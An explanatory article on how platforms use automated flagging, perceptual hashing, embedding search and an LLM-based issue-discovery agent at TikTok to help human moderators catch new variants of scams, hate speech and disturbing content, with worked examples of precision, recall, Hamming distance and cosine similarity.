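# Using automated flagging to help human moderators find and judge new variants of harmful content

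## What automated flagging does and what counts as a new variant

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules, and removing or restricting posts that break them. On large platforms, software checks posts first. It removes some outright and flags others that may break a rule. A moderator, who may be a paid worker or a volunteer, then decides whether each flagged post breaks a rule.

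Moderators work from a written policy, whose rules and definitions are more detailed than the short rules a platform shows its users. Engineers train much of the flagging software on examples that people have labelled according to the same policy. A new variant is an item that breaks a rule in a form that the existing detectors or the written policy do not cover.

*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) traces automated moderation back to spam filters, lists of forbidden words and software that matched known images of child abuse. In 2017 Facebook described its "fairly recent" use of artificial intelligence against violent extremist posts. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. The 2020 pandemic reduced the number of moderators at work while people spent more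 time online, and platforms kept the automation they adopted then. In the first quarter of 2026 TikTok removed 184.0 million videos, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, and automated systems detected and took down 178.0 million of them, according to the South African news site IT-Online. TikTok restored 8.8 million videos after further review.

### One post from upload to decision

Bitdefender's *Global Scam Machines* (2026) documents a real example of an investment scam that a platform has already banned. Between February 9 and March 5, 2026, researchers at the security company counted 310 advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms that used a shared playbook, in at least 25 countries and more than 15 languages. In the most widespread script, a journalist confronts the head of a bank on live television, and the banker tears off the microphone and storms out. The ad leads to a fake news article,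 which leads to a sign-up form. A caller then presses the victim to deposit money on a sham trading platform. The campaigns keep the same script but change the names and language from country to country.

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, describes how the company screens uploads. If somebody uploads the banker clip, software examines its images, sound, title, description and keywords before it appears. If the software finds nothing, the clip goes live. If it finds a violation with high confidence, it removes the clip automatically. TikTok reserves automatic removal for clear-cut violations such as nudity. If the software finds a possible violation with less confidence, it sends the clip to a moderator.

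The flagged clip now sits in a review queue, the list of flagged items waiting for a moderator. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) describes this stage at Facebook and Instagram. Each reviewer has a queue of posts to judge one by one and can pass hard cases to specialists. Meta sends posts that depend on context to teams with the right language and subject knowledge. The moderator may also see a machine suggestion, which is anything the software shows about an item, such as a label, score, highlight or reason. For example, TikTok's software picks out the video frames that may contain a violation.

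Checks continue after the clip goes live. Users can report it, and their reports also count as flags. If the clip draws many views, TikTok's software may send it to a moderator to check again. If TikTok removes it, the uploader can appeal, and moderators decide whether to restore it.

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators recognise for their expertise in illegal content. These notices lead to very few removals compared with software. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 171.8 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, 155,213 that followed ordinary notices of illegal content and 1,116 that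 followed notices from trusted flaggers. Despite their small number, outside flags matter for finding new variants, because a person can object to a post that resembles nothing in the platform's records.

Finding a post and deciding what to do about it are separate steps, and software can do either. The EU's public database of moderation decisions has a field for each. In one entry, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* for a text posted in May 2026, TikTok said it had used automated measures both to detect the violation and to decide on it.

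Researchers use the term "human in the loop" for a person who takes part in decisions that software prepares or proposes. Mahlow's (2026) review of moderation research, *Factors That Matter*, found that definitions of the term differ considerably between academic disciplines, and identified 14 factors that influence whether a person's involvement is meaningful. The term covers both a moderator who judges every flagged clip and one who sees only appeals, but the second will rarely see a new variant that the software missed, because appeals are usually against removals.

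### Four ways for the scam to return

Taking down one ad rarely ends a scam like this. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, examined 63 advertisers behind political scam ads on Meta's platforms. Meta had removed ads from all 63 within the previous 12 months, yet nearly half were still advertising, according to The Star's *Deepfake political scam ads surge on Meta platforms, watchdog says* (2025). Which detector fails depends on what the operators change from one ad to the next.

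The easiest change to make is to alter the same image. The operators crop the picture of the banker, mirror it, or put a coloured border around it. An exact digital fingerprint of the original file won't match these copies, because changing even one pixel produces a different fingerprint. Platforms therefore also use a perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image or video that changes little when somebody slightly alters the item. A resized or recompressed picture still matches, but a heavy crop or a large caption can change the code so much that the software no longer matches the copy to the original.

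Operators can instead keep the message and disguise the wording. Bitdefender found ads that replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same to a reader. Computers store the two as different characters, so a filter that searches for "invest" finds no match. Paraphrasing can also evade the filter, since an ad for "a second salary from your sofa" may contain no word on the filter's list. Image matching doesn't help either if the picture is new. Some detectors instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent items so that those with similar meaning or appearance lie close together.

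Only the detector has failed, because a moderator who saw either of these posts would probably recognise the scam at once, and the written policy covers both.

New variants are harder to handle when the policy has a gap too. Suppose the policy defines an investment scam by a promise of high returns or a fake endorsement, and the operators switch to a story about a dead celebrity's will. The ad invites people to read what the will revealed, without promising or recommending anything, and the talk of trading begins only on the page behind the link. This is still investment fraud, a familiar violation, but in a form that the policy does not mention. Stories of this type made up about 40% of the campaigns in Bitdefender's data, compared with about 35% for the banking scandals.

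This defeats the classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort items into categories. People label those examples by the written policy, so a form that the policy omits is either missing from the training data or labelled "harmless". A moderator who follows the policy exactly will also clear the ad. TikTok uses moderators' decisions as feedback for its models. With this kind of feedback, one wrong clearance can make the software more likely to pass the next ad of the same type.

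Lastly, the operators may do something the policy has no heading for. Suppose the page behind the banker clip asks visitors to read a few sentences aloud "to confirm their identity" instead of asking for a deposit, and the operators use the recordings to clone their voices. The post still breaks a general rule against deceiving users, but no detailed definition describes it and no labelled examples exist. A classifier that can only choose among known categories will put the post in the wrong one or pass it as normal. The platform then depends on signals that need no category, such as user complaints or a sudden surge of similar-looking posts.

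Whether content counts as a new variant of an old violation or a new kind of violation depends partly on how finely a policy divides its subject. *When Rules Fall Short* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TikTok's issue-discovery system, which treats a video as a variant if it belongs under an existing sub-category whose text doesn't cover it, and as a new issue if it fits no existing sub-category.

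Real posts often combine several of these changes, and some tricks lie outside the post. In Italy, the scam ads displayed links to the websites of real restaurants in Florence, but a hidden redirect sent anyone who clicked to the scam, so neither the image nor the text of the ad revealed the destination.

### Precision, recall, prevalence and threshold

Prevalence is the share of all items, or of all views, that break a given rule. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that get flagged. Most detectors give each item a score, and the threshold is the score above which the software flags the item or acts on it.

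Ten invented posts, with invented scores from a scam detector, make the measures concrete.

| Post | Score | Scam? |
|---|---|---|
| Banker clip, original | 0.97 | Yes |
| Banker clip, cropped | 0.92 | Yes |
| News report warning about the banker clip | 0.81 | No |
| Same sales pitch with Cyrillic letters | 0.74 | Yes |
| Savings offer from a real bank | 0.63 | No |
| Question about pension funds | 0.41 | No |
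| Comedy sketch set in a TV studio | 0.35 | No |
| Ad about a celebrity's will | 0.22 | Yes |
| Recipe video | 0.05 | No |
| Holiday photo | 0.02 | No |

Four of the ten posts are scams, so prevalence is 40%. At a threshold of 0.60, the software flags five posts, three of which are scams. Precision is therefore three out of five, or 60%. Recall is three out of four, or 75%, because the software misses the ad about the will. At a threshold of 0.90, it flags only two posts, both scams, so precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 50%. The platform has to lower the threshold to 0.20 to catch the ad about the will. Recall then reaches 100%, but a moderator has to review eight flagged posts, half of which are harmless. New variants tend to get low scores because the detector was trained on older forms.

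A fifth measure, accuracy, is misleading because prevalence on a real platform is far below 40%. Accuracy is the share of all items, flagged or not, that the software classifies correctly. If one post in 200 breaks a rule, software that never flags anything is 99.5% accurate but has a recall of zero. The platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025, as Trujillo and colleagues list them, show that recall can be low even when accuracy is close to 1. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a precision of 0.96, but a recall of 0.52. YouTube, which reported on ads separately, gave an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.0015 for users' posts.

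A high reported recall also needs careful interpretation. TikTok reported a recall of 0.938. Social Media Today, a trade publication, gives the same number in its account of TikTok's European figures, but as the share of violating content that automated systems acted on without human review (93.8%). The match suggests that TikTok measured its software against the violations it had found, whether through software or other means. If so, a variant that nobody found would not lower the figure.

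### Why platforms still ask people

Humans are doing a shrinking share of the work. Automated systems took down 87% of the videos TikTok removed in the last quarter of 2025 and 97% in the next quarter, based on totals reported by IT-Online. TikTok says large language models can make moderation more precise and consistent than human review. Meta, which is moving review work from people to AI, counts scams whose operators keep changing tactics among the tasks "better-suited to technology", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. That is plausible for cropped pictures and swapped letters, where the policy is settled and speed matters, but less obvious for the ad about the will, where the first problem is that the policy does not mention it.

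The material left for human moderators is often the most complex and distressing, according to *Inside content moderation* (2025) from the Berlin research institute HIIG. Judging much of it depends on context. The news report in the table uses the same pictures as the scam it warns about. Meta gives the example of a racial slur, which one person uses as an attack and another, from the group it targets, uses for self-empowerment. Whether a post is bullying may depend on how two people know each other, which the post may not show.

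The rules change as well. TikTok has staff who investigate new kinds of harm, add keywords and detection rules, and check that the old ones are still proportionate. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether to ban the page that collects voices before any detector can apply that decision.

Error rates also differ across languages. According to internal Meta documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen and cited by the American digital-rights group EFF, algorithms meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. If that means 77 of every 100 deletions were wrong, precision in Arabic was 23%. The figure is several years old, but EFF reports that researchers in the region still find moderation overzealous. EFF also cites a 2025 study by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in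 training data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, in part because companies hire few annotators who speak them.

Outsiders can check little about how accurate automated moderation is. The EU requires large platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each of its 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that, of the eight largest social media platforms, only Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy for all 24. X reported it for seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language.

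## Finding altered copies and reworded versions of known material

Once a moderator has confirmed that the banker clip is a scam, the platform can look for other copies automatically. Software compares each new upload with a database of confirmed items. This matching measures how closely the upload resembles particular items that people have already judged, whereas a classifier estimates whether it belongs to a broad category such as "scam". A moderator who doubts a match can therefore look at the earlier item.

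Platforms can build their own hash banks or share them. In its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found shared databases for child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and intimate image abuse, but none for fraudulent advertisements. Companies can share hashes without sharing the pictures, according to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). However, a hash can still reveal something about the picture. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) cites attacks that rebuilt recognisable images from the hashes of three well-known systems, including Facebook's.

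### How a perceptual hash works

Ofcom illustrates the idea with a hash of only 25 digits. Software converts a photo to greyscale, divides it into a five-by-five grid and writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether the square is lighter or darker than average. If somebody saves the photo again at lower quality, most squares stay on the same side of the average, so most digits stay the same.

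PDQ, the image hash that Facebook released in 2019, has 256 digits, or bits. The documentation for one version of it, on the software site pkg.go.dev, sets out the steps:

1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels and convert it to shades of grey.
2. Smooth it and reduce it to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
3. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. Keep only the 16 by 16 block of values for the broadest patterns.
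4. Compare each of these 256 values with their median. Write 1 if the value is higher and 0 if it is not.

Recompression and resizing mostly affect fine detail, which the third step discards. PDQ also gives each image a quality score, because a nearly blank image has too few features to produce a useful hash.

To compare two hashes, the software counts the positions at which they differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. Two PDQ hashes can differ by 0 to 256 bits.

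Since the median splits the values in half, the hashes of two unrelated images agree at any given position about half the time. Comparing them is like counting heads in 256 coin tosses, so on average 128 bits differ, with a standard deviation of 8. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, found almost exactly this in about 50 million random pairings from a collection of a million Flickr photos. They also edited 250,000 of the photos and compared each edited copy with its original. The table converts the averages in the study's 2022 preprint into bits.

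| Image compared with the original | Average differing bits, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Same image, saved at low quality | 2 |
| Same image, enlarged by half | 6 |
| Same image, as a small thumbnail | 18 |
| Same image with a small watermark | 26 |
| Same image with 5% cropped from each side | 83 |
| Unrelated image | 128 |

PDQ's developers recommend treating two images as a match if their hashes differ by 31 bits or fewer. A recompressed picture of the banker differs from the original by about 2 bits, while an unrelated picture differs by about 128.

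*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) describes a test of the PDQ image hash for the Australian Federal Police, using 225,887 images from ten child abuse investigations. An altered copy counted as a match if its hash differed from the original's by at most 30 bits. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images still matched. After the addition of a large opaque logo, just under half did. Matching cropped images was harder still. Removing less than 5% of an image could push it past the limit, and after a cut of about 20%, the hash was little closer to the original's than a random picture's would be.

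### What a looser limit gains and costs

Raising the limit from 31 to 90 bits would catch the average cropped copy in the table, but it would also produce false matches. If the bits of unrelated images behaved exactly like coin tosses, almost no pairs would fall within 31 bits of each other, but about one pair in a million would fall within 90. A platform with a million images in its bank compares each upload with all of them, so it could expect about one false match per upload.

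In practice, false matches start at limits well below 90 because real pictures share layouts. Dalins and colleagues found that some bits tended towards 1 or 0 within a single type of material. Their example is passport photos, which nearly all show a head and shoulders against a flat background. Television interviews also share a layout, so with a loose limit the banker clip might match harmless footage from the same studio.

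The police researchers also tried computing extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of each image. On average, the closest of these hashes was about 57 bits from a cropped copy's hash. That is a large improvement, but using it would mean raising the limit to nearly 60, and the researchers warned of slower searches and more false matches. A platform can accept more false matches if they go to a moderator, where each wastes a little time, than if they trigger automatic removal of legitimate posts.

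Video matching builds on the same technique. One method, vPDQ, hashes individual frames and measures what share of them closely match frames in the bank. Another, TMK+PDQF, averages features across the frames and compares this short summary first, then checks a longer record of how the picture changes over time. In the Australian tests, TMK+PDQF recognised every video re-encoded at a lower bitrate, but was unlikely to recognise those with more than 20% of the picture cropped away.

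### Searching by embedding

Perceptual hashing compares how whole images look, not what they show. Ofcom points out that photos of two different hamburgers may match if they look similar, while two very different photos of the same hamburger should not. If the scammers refilm the banker scene with new actors and a new set, the new version's hash will probably be very different from the original's.

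Embeddings can find such a remake, because the neural network that computes them has learned from many examples to give similar items similar lists of numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To calculate it, the software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

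A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the original banker clip has the embedding (3, 4) and the remake has (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both lists have a length of 5, so dividing by 5 × 5 gives a similarity of 0.96. A recipe video at (4, −3) scores 0 against the original.

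Suppose a news programme warns viewers about the scam and plays the original clip. Its embedding might be (5, 12), which gives a similarity of 63/65, or about 0.97. The warning is closer to the scam than the remake is, so any threshold low enough to catch the remake will also flag the warning. Criticism and parody cause the same problem because they reuse the words and pictures of their targets.

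Which images a neural network matches depends on how engineers trained it. Copy detectors learn to recognise edited versions of the same image, while general-purpose embeddings capture what an image shows. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that general-purpose embeddings cope well with heavy changes of shape and position but may match different photographs of the same object. Their benchmark used banks of up to 98,985 images and allowed one false match per ten million comparisons. At that rate, the best copy detectors found up to 75.5% of the altered images, and the general-purpose model DINOv2 found 65.0%. In a bank of ten million items, the same rate would still produce about one false match per upload.

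Many systems start with the test that takes less computation. *MONET* (2026) used a perceptual hash to remove simple duplicates from a large image dataset, then a learned copy detector to find flips, large crops and colour changes. *The Faiss library* (2024) describes a similar search for moderation. People label images and videos that violate policy, and software stores their embeddings in an index. The software then retrieves the stored items nearest to each upload, known as its nearest neighbours, and passes them to another classifier or a person for further checks.

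*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok uses embedding search to find videos from harmful trends that its classifiers have not yet learned to detect. The search starts from a small set of "seed" videos that represent the trend. Moderators supply some of these, and software proposes others, partly by clustering. The system scores each new video by its highest cosine similarity to any seed, and the score determines the action, such as sending the video for review or restricting it.

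The researchers trained the embedding on 430 million videos, more than half of which had detailed labels. Training moved videos with the same risk label closer together and videos that looked alike but had different labels further apart. This should help separate a scam from a news report about it, if the labels distinguish the two. In tests on four moderation tasks, between 69% and 89% of the 200 top-ranked videos were relevant, compared with between 9% and 56% for CLIP, a general-purpose embedding.

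On three live trends, the system found between 96% and 100% of the violating videos, while the existing classifier found no more than about 2%. The system could respond to a new trend within a day, while updating a classifier took five days on average. The recall figures call for some caution because the trends were small, with 120 to 225 videos each, and Liang and colleagues do not explain how they established the totals, so videos that both systems missed may not be in the count. They also do not report precision for these trends. Still, the comparison shows that a classifier may catch very little of a new trend before engineers retrain it, and that a few good examples can add a lot in the meantime.

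### Spelling, word lists and new slurs

For text, the simplest fix is to convert each post to a standard form before searching it. Software can replace look-alike characters, remove stray punctuation and ignore capitalization. This restores the ordinary word "invest" in the sales pitch with Cyrillic letters. Replacing look-alikes can also damage harmless text, since Russian is written in Cyrillic. A well-designed system therefore keeps the original wording and replaces look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets.

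Standard spelling only helps if the word is on the list. Lists go out of date as people coin new insults, and contain words that are usually harmless. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, combined several public lists of hateful terms and found that one of them included "India". They removed such words, partly because software looking for similar terms would otherwise have added the names of other countries. This left 749 words.

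To update the list, the researchers computed embeddings for the words in a collection of posts and looked for those close to a known hateful term. The method relies on people's tendency to use a new slur in the same kinds of sentences as an old one. Any word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 became a candidate. They checked every candidate by hand and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant. In the best-performing version, the list grew to 1,433 words.

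The expanded list improved a random forest, an older type of classifier, on about 86,000 labelled tweets. Accuracy rose from 79% to 85%, and recall for hateful posts rose from 74% to 93%. Results with newer language models were less consistent. One model classified 82% of another set of tweets correctly without a list, 89% with the original list and 83% with the expanded list.

Ali and colleagues also report that older classifiers fell from 90% accuracy to 76% on a newer dataset, and take this as a sign that language had changed. But the newer tweets date from 2016 and 2017, about when other researchers built the original classifiers. Differences in how people collected and labelled the two datasets could explain much of the drop.

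A further test used 76,378 unlabelled tweets from 2021 and 2022. The team's system flagged 663 and a commercial service flagged 678, with 598 in common. Most of the 65 tweets that only the team's system caught contained newer terms, but the researchers' examples include "typical sigma behavior", which many moderators would leave up. Without labels for the whole set, nobody can tell which system was more accurate. Word embeddings seem useful for suggesting additions to a list, but more than a third of the suggestions were wrong, so a person still has to approve them.

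### Meaning that depends on context

Newer language models take the surrounding words into account when they compute a word's embedding, so "salad" in a recipe and "salads" as an insult to a group of strangers get different embeddings. In principle, such a model can recognise an attack that contains no listed word.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested how well five commercial services do this. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to these services, which websites can use to score text for hate speech. The queries came from four collections of posts already labelled as hateful or harmless, in roughly equal numbers. The table shows the results for two of these collections, one of longer comments with explicit hate speech and one of real posts in which the hate is mostly implied, for example through stereotypes.

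| Service | Explicit hate missed | Harmless posts flagged (explicit set) | Implied hate missed | Harmless posts flagged (implied set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 17.1% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company) | 20.9% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

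All five services missed more hate speech when it was implied. Google's missed the least in both sets, but only by flagging more than half of the harmless posts. On a real platform, where hateful posts are a small minority, even the services with lower rates of false flags would fill much of the review queue with harmless posts.

Some of the misses came from the choice of threshold. On a third collection, which a language model had partly written, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful posts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Yet when a random hateful post was compared with a random harmless one, Perspective scored the hateful post higher about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful posts but also flagged more harmless ones.

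The researchers examined 1,086 missed posts and 928 wrongly flagged ones to find out what caused the errors. Implied hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses, depending on the service, and unfamiliar names for the targeted group accounted for another 8% to 15%. Spelling variations accounted for at most 3%, though the collections may have contained few of them. The wrongly flagged posts included neutral sentences that mentioned a minority and replies that argued against hate speech. The services relied heavily on group names, so they tended to flag harmless posts that contained one and miss hateful posts that didn't.

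The true miss rates may be somewhat lower than the table shows. For 19% to 30% of the supposed misses, the researchers either disagreed that the post was hateful or marked it "unsure", because they could not tell whether it was hateful, needed more context or could not work out why the service had passed it. The providers may also have improved their models since 2024. The pattern still matters for new variants, because a rewording that drops the expected name removes the signal these services relied on.

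A video's meaning may depend on how its images, sound and text combine. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes a clip with an empty bowl captioned "breakfast", a slow song about wanting a perfect body, and a coded hashtag. Each part is harmless alone, but together they promote an eating disorder. The platform cannot ban the hashtag, because other people use it for something innocent.

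A model that examines picture, sound and text together has a better chance of detecting such a clip, but somebody has to teach it what the references currently mean. The researchers propose maintaining an up-to-date collection of examples. People who know the content at first hand, such as people in recovery who come across it, would explain the references, and clinicians would judge whether the content promotes harmful behaviour. The team is still building a prototype and has not yet shown that the approach improves detection. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) argue in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that disguise also hinders the writer, because the more heavily somebody disguises a message, the fewer readers will understand it.

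### Why a match still needs checking

A new post can match known material without breaking the rule. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends that people review possible hash matches, because unrelated images can have similar hashes and attackers can create false matches on purpose. Review can make storage more expensive, since the platform may need to keep a small version of each banked picture for comparison as well as its hash. Review also guards against errors in the bank. If a moderator confirmed a harmless picture as harmful by mistake, the software will keep flagging every copy of it.

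Even a perfect match can mislead when the surrounding post is different. The news programme may show the banker clip frame for frame, and a victim may post it to warn friends. So a moderator needs to see the caption, sound and any link, as well as the two matching images.

The same applies to material that a moderator has approved. A platform can keep a second bank of cleared items so that people do not have to judge the same popular picture repeatedly. Suppose a moderator clears an ordinary portrait of the banker, and a week later someone posts the identical portrait with a promise of guaranteed profits and a link to a fake trading site. The earlier decision is a reason to skip another review of the portrait, but the software still has to check the new text and link, which the moderator never approved.

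## Finding violations that the written policy does not yet describe

Matching works only after a moderator has confirmed an example. Nobody has confirmed the first ad about the celebrity's will, and a moderator who follows the written policy would clear it. Somebody has to notice that the ad breaks the rule in a way the policy does not describe before the platform can search for similar ads or train a detector.

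Yu and colleagues give real examples of a variant and a new issue in their account of TikTok's issue-discovery system. The variant was stickers reading "#teamwork" that prompt viewers to like or follow. TikTok's clickbait policy covers false promises of interaction, but its definition did not mention these stickers. The new issue was AI-generated videos in which food turns into human-like figures, often with eating noises and shots of someone eating the same food. These videos can disturb viewers, but they fitted no sub-category of TikTok's policy on unpleasant content.

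### Why ordinary classifiers fail

A classifier learns a category from labelled examples, and a new variant has few or none. *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025), a survey of research on this problem, describes another obstacle, the "closed-world assumption" that every item belongs to one of the categories in the training data, which was not true of the food video.

Software can flag any item that looks unlike its training data. He et al. contrast this with category discovery, which also sorts the unfamiliar items into groups. They compare category discovery to the work of botanists, who use labelled specimens to sort newly collected plants into known species and pick out possible new ones. Groups are more useful to a policy team than single odd videos, because a definition has to capture what many videos have in common.

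But a new dance craze may differ from the training data as much as a new scam does, so the platform also needs a way to tell which unfamiliar videos are harmful.

Video makes the grouping harder. Safaei and Patel (2026), in *Video Generalized Category Discovery*, point out that labelled examples of known categories dominate training, which biases a model towards those categories. Motion blur and background clutter add errors, and the model can interpret a video differently from one frame to the next. To reduce these problems, they reserve half of a set of small specialist networks for new categories. Their method beat earlier ones on three datasets of human-action videos, but grouping actions does not require deciding which are harmful.

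### Four steps from a video to a draft policy

TikTok's system uses a multimodal language model, which can process images as well as text. The model acts as an "agent" that can call other software. For each video, the agent receives eight frames, the title, any stickers, the on-screen text and a transcript of the speech. TikTok runs a separate agent for each broad category, such as clickbait, so several agents can check the same video at once.

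**Recall suspicious videos.** The agent first looks for anything that might belong to the category, including forms that the policy omits. Its instructions therefore give the rule's purpose instead of its wording. The clickbait rule has three purposes: likes and follows should reflect genuine interest, creators should compete fairly, and a video should deliver what viewers expect. The agent drops any video that undermines none of these. For the ad about the will, a similar test might be whether the ad leads people towards handing over money under a false impression. The ad could fail that test without promising any returns, as long as the software also checks the page behind the link.

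The agent then removes videos that the policy already covers. It compares each remaining video with the definition of every sub-category and discards the video if one of them fits. If its confidence is low, it can check the score from the classifier that TikTok already uses for the category. That classifier was trained on the existing policy and tends to score new forms as normal. This weakness is useful here because if a video looked suspicious in the first step and the classifier still scores it as normal, the policy probably does not cover it.

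To separate variants from new issues, the software sorts the remaining videos into clusters, or groups of similar items, in two stages. First, it checks each video individually to see whether it is close enough to an existing sub-category to count as a variant. It then groups the videos that were not close to any sub-category.

The agent drafts a policy change by summarising each cluster, writing a new or revised definition and picking representative examples. People then review the draft. For a cluster of horror videos, the agent proposed a definition that included content that "features clowns, frightening girls, ghosts, and similar figures in dark tones". The reviewers' version describes "a terrifying viewing ambiance through eerie visual elements and color tones" and gives clowns and ghosts as examples. A clown in dark tones seems to have been enough to meet the agent's definition, which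 could have caught a Halloween costume video.

According to *CHAIRO* (2026), rules that language models write by summarising violating content may adapt poorly to particular cases, because they are usually written separately from the moderation decisions they are meant to guide. Reviewers therefore have reason to test a draft rule on borderline videos as well as on the cluster it summarises.

### One assignment by hand

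TikTok's best results came from clustering by embedding. The software embeds each sub-category's written definition and uses the result as the starting centre of a cluster. It also embeds each video by averaging the embeddings of its frames and text. If the video's cosine similarity to at least one centre is 0.4 or higher, it joins the most similar cluster as a variant; otherwise, it goes into a holding group of possible new issues.

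Whenever a video joins a cluster, the centre moves towards it:

new centre = (video + (C + 1) × old centre) / (C + 2)

C is the number of videos that joined earlier, so the centre is the average of the definition and all the videos so far. The definition has the same weight as a single video.

Suppose, with invented two-number embeddings, that the definition of "false promises of interaction" is at (0.8, 0.6) and the definition of another sub-category, "emotional bait", is at (0, 1). The "#teamwork" video is at (1, 0). All three lists have a length of 1, so the similarity is just the sum of the products:

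- False promises: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8
- Emotional bait: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0

The highest similarity, 0.8, is above 0.4, so the video joins "false promises" as a variant. No video has joined this category before, so C is 0 and the new centre is halfway between the definition and the video, at (0.9, 0.3).

A second video then arrives at (0.8, −0.6). Its similarity to the new centre is about 0.57, so it also counts as a variant. But its similarity to the original definition is only 0.28, so if it had arrived first, the software would have put it in the holding group as a possible new issue. The order in which videos arrive can therefore change the result, and a few wrong assignments can move a cluster away from its original definition.

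In the second stage, a standard method such as k-means divides the holding group. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the items, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Someone has to choose the number of groups in advance, and TikTok's researchers chose four after trying different values. K-means then produces four groups whether the videos contain two new issues or nine, so one issue may be split across two groups, or two issues combined in one. He and colleagues call estimating the number of new categories a significant unsolved problem, and most of the methods they reviewed for finding entirely new categories avoid it, for example by assuming that the number is known.

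TikTok also tried a version without embeddings. The agent kept a written summary of each cluster in memory, compared each video with the summaries and revised them as videos joined. This version avoided computing and storing embeddings but sorted the videos less accurately.

### How well the system worked

Yu and colleagues tested the agent on two categories, clickbait and "unpleasant and disturbing content". It had to sort each video into one of four classes: normal, already covered, variant or new issue. They compared it with classifiers trained on thousands of normal and already covered videos but only 64 examples of variants and new issues, because such examples are usually scarce. The agent had no training examples.

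| | Clickbait | Disturbing content |
|---|---|---|
| Test videos | 24,670 | 21,890 |
| Share that were variants or new issues | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Macro-F1, TikTok's system | 62.9 | 58.8 |
| Macro-F1, best trained classifier | 36.9 | 36.7 |
| Weighted F1, TikTok's system | 92.9 | 90.9 |
| Weighted F1, best trained classifier | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| Average precision, TikTok's system | 59.1% | 67.4% |
| Average recall, TikTok's system | 70.5% | 57.9% |

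F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scam detector in the ten-post example had a precision of 60% and a recall of 75% at a threshold of 0.60, which gives an F1 of about 67%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the classes, so the few new issues count as much as the many normal videos. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size. On disturbing content, the two methods have almost the same weighted F1 because both handle the common classes well, but their macro-F1 scores differ by 22 points.

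More examples helped the trained classifiers, but they still scored far below the agent even with 512 examples of new clickbait. Without its tools, the agent had only the language model and the written policy, and it scored 36.8 on clickbait, about the same as the trained classifiers. Access to TikTok's existing classifier raised this to 54.6, and adding embeddings raised it to 62.9. A platform that only gives its policy to a language model should therefore expect lower scores than those in the table.

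Clustering was the weakest part. The researchers measured it with the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means perfect agreement with people's labels and 0 means no better than random. The embedding version scored 0.39 on clickbait and 0.47 on disturbing content. This test used only videos that were true variants or new issues, so in practice errors from the earlier steps would make the clusters less accurate. The scores may also be somewhat too high if the researchers used the same videos to choose the 0.4 limit and the number of groups.

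In April 2025, TikTok ran a live test of the effect on what users saw. It labelled the same training videos under the old clickbait policy and under the version the agent had produced, trained a classifier on each set of labels, and gave both classifiers the same amount of traffic. Videos with new issues received about 47 of every million views under the old policy and 40 under the new one, a fall of 14.9%. The old classifier went live 12 days before the new one, so unless the averages cover the same days, a change in what people uploaded could explain part of the difference. The test did not cover disturbing content.

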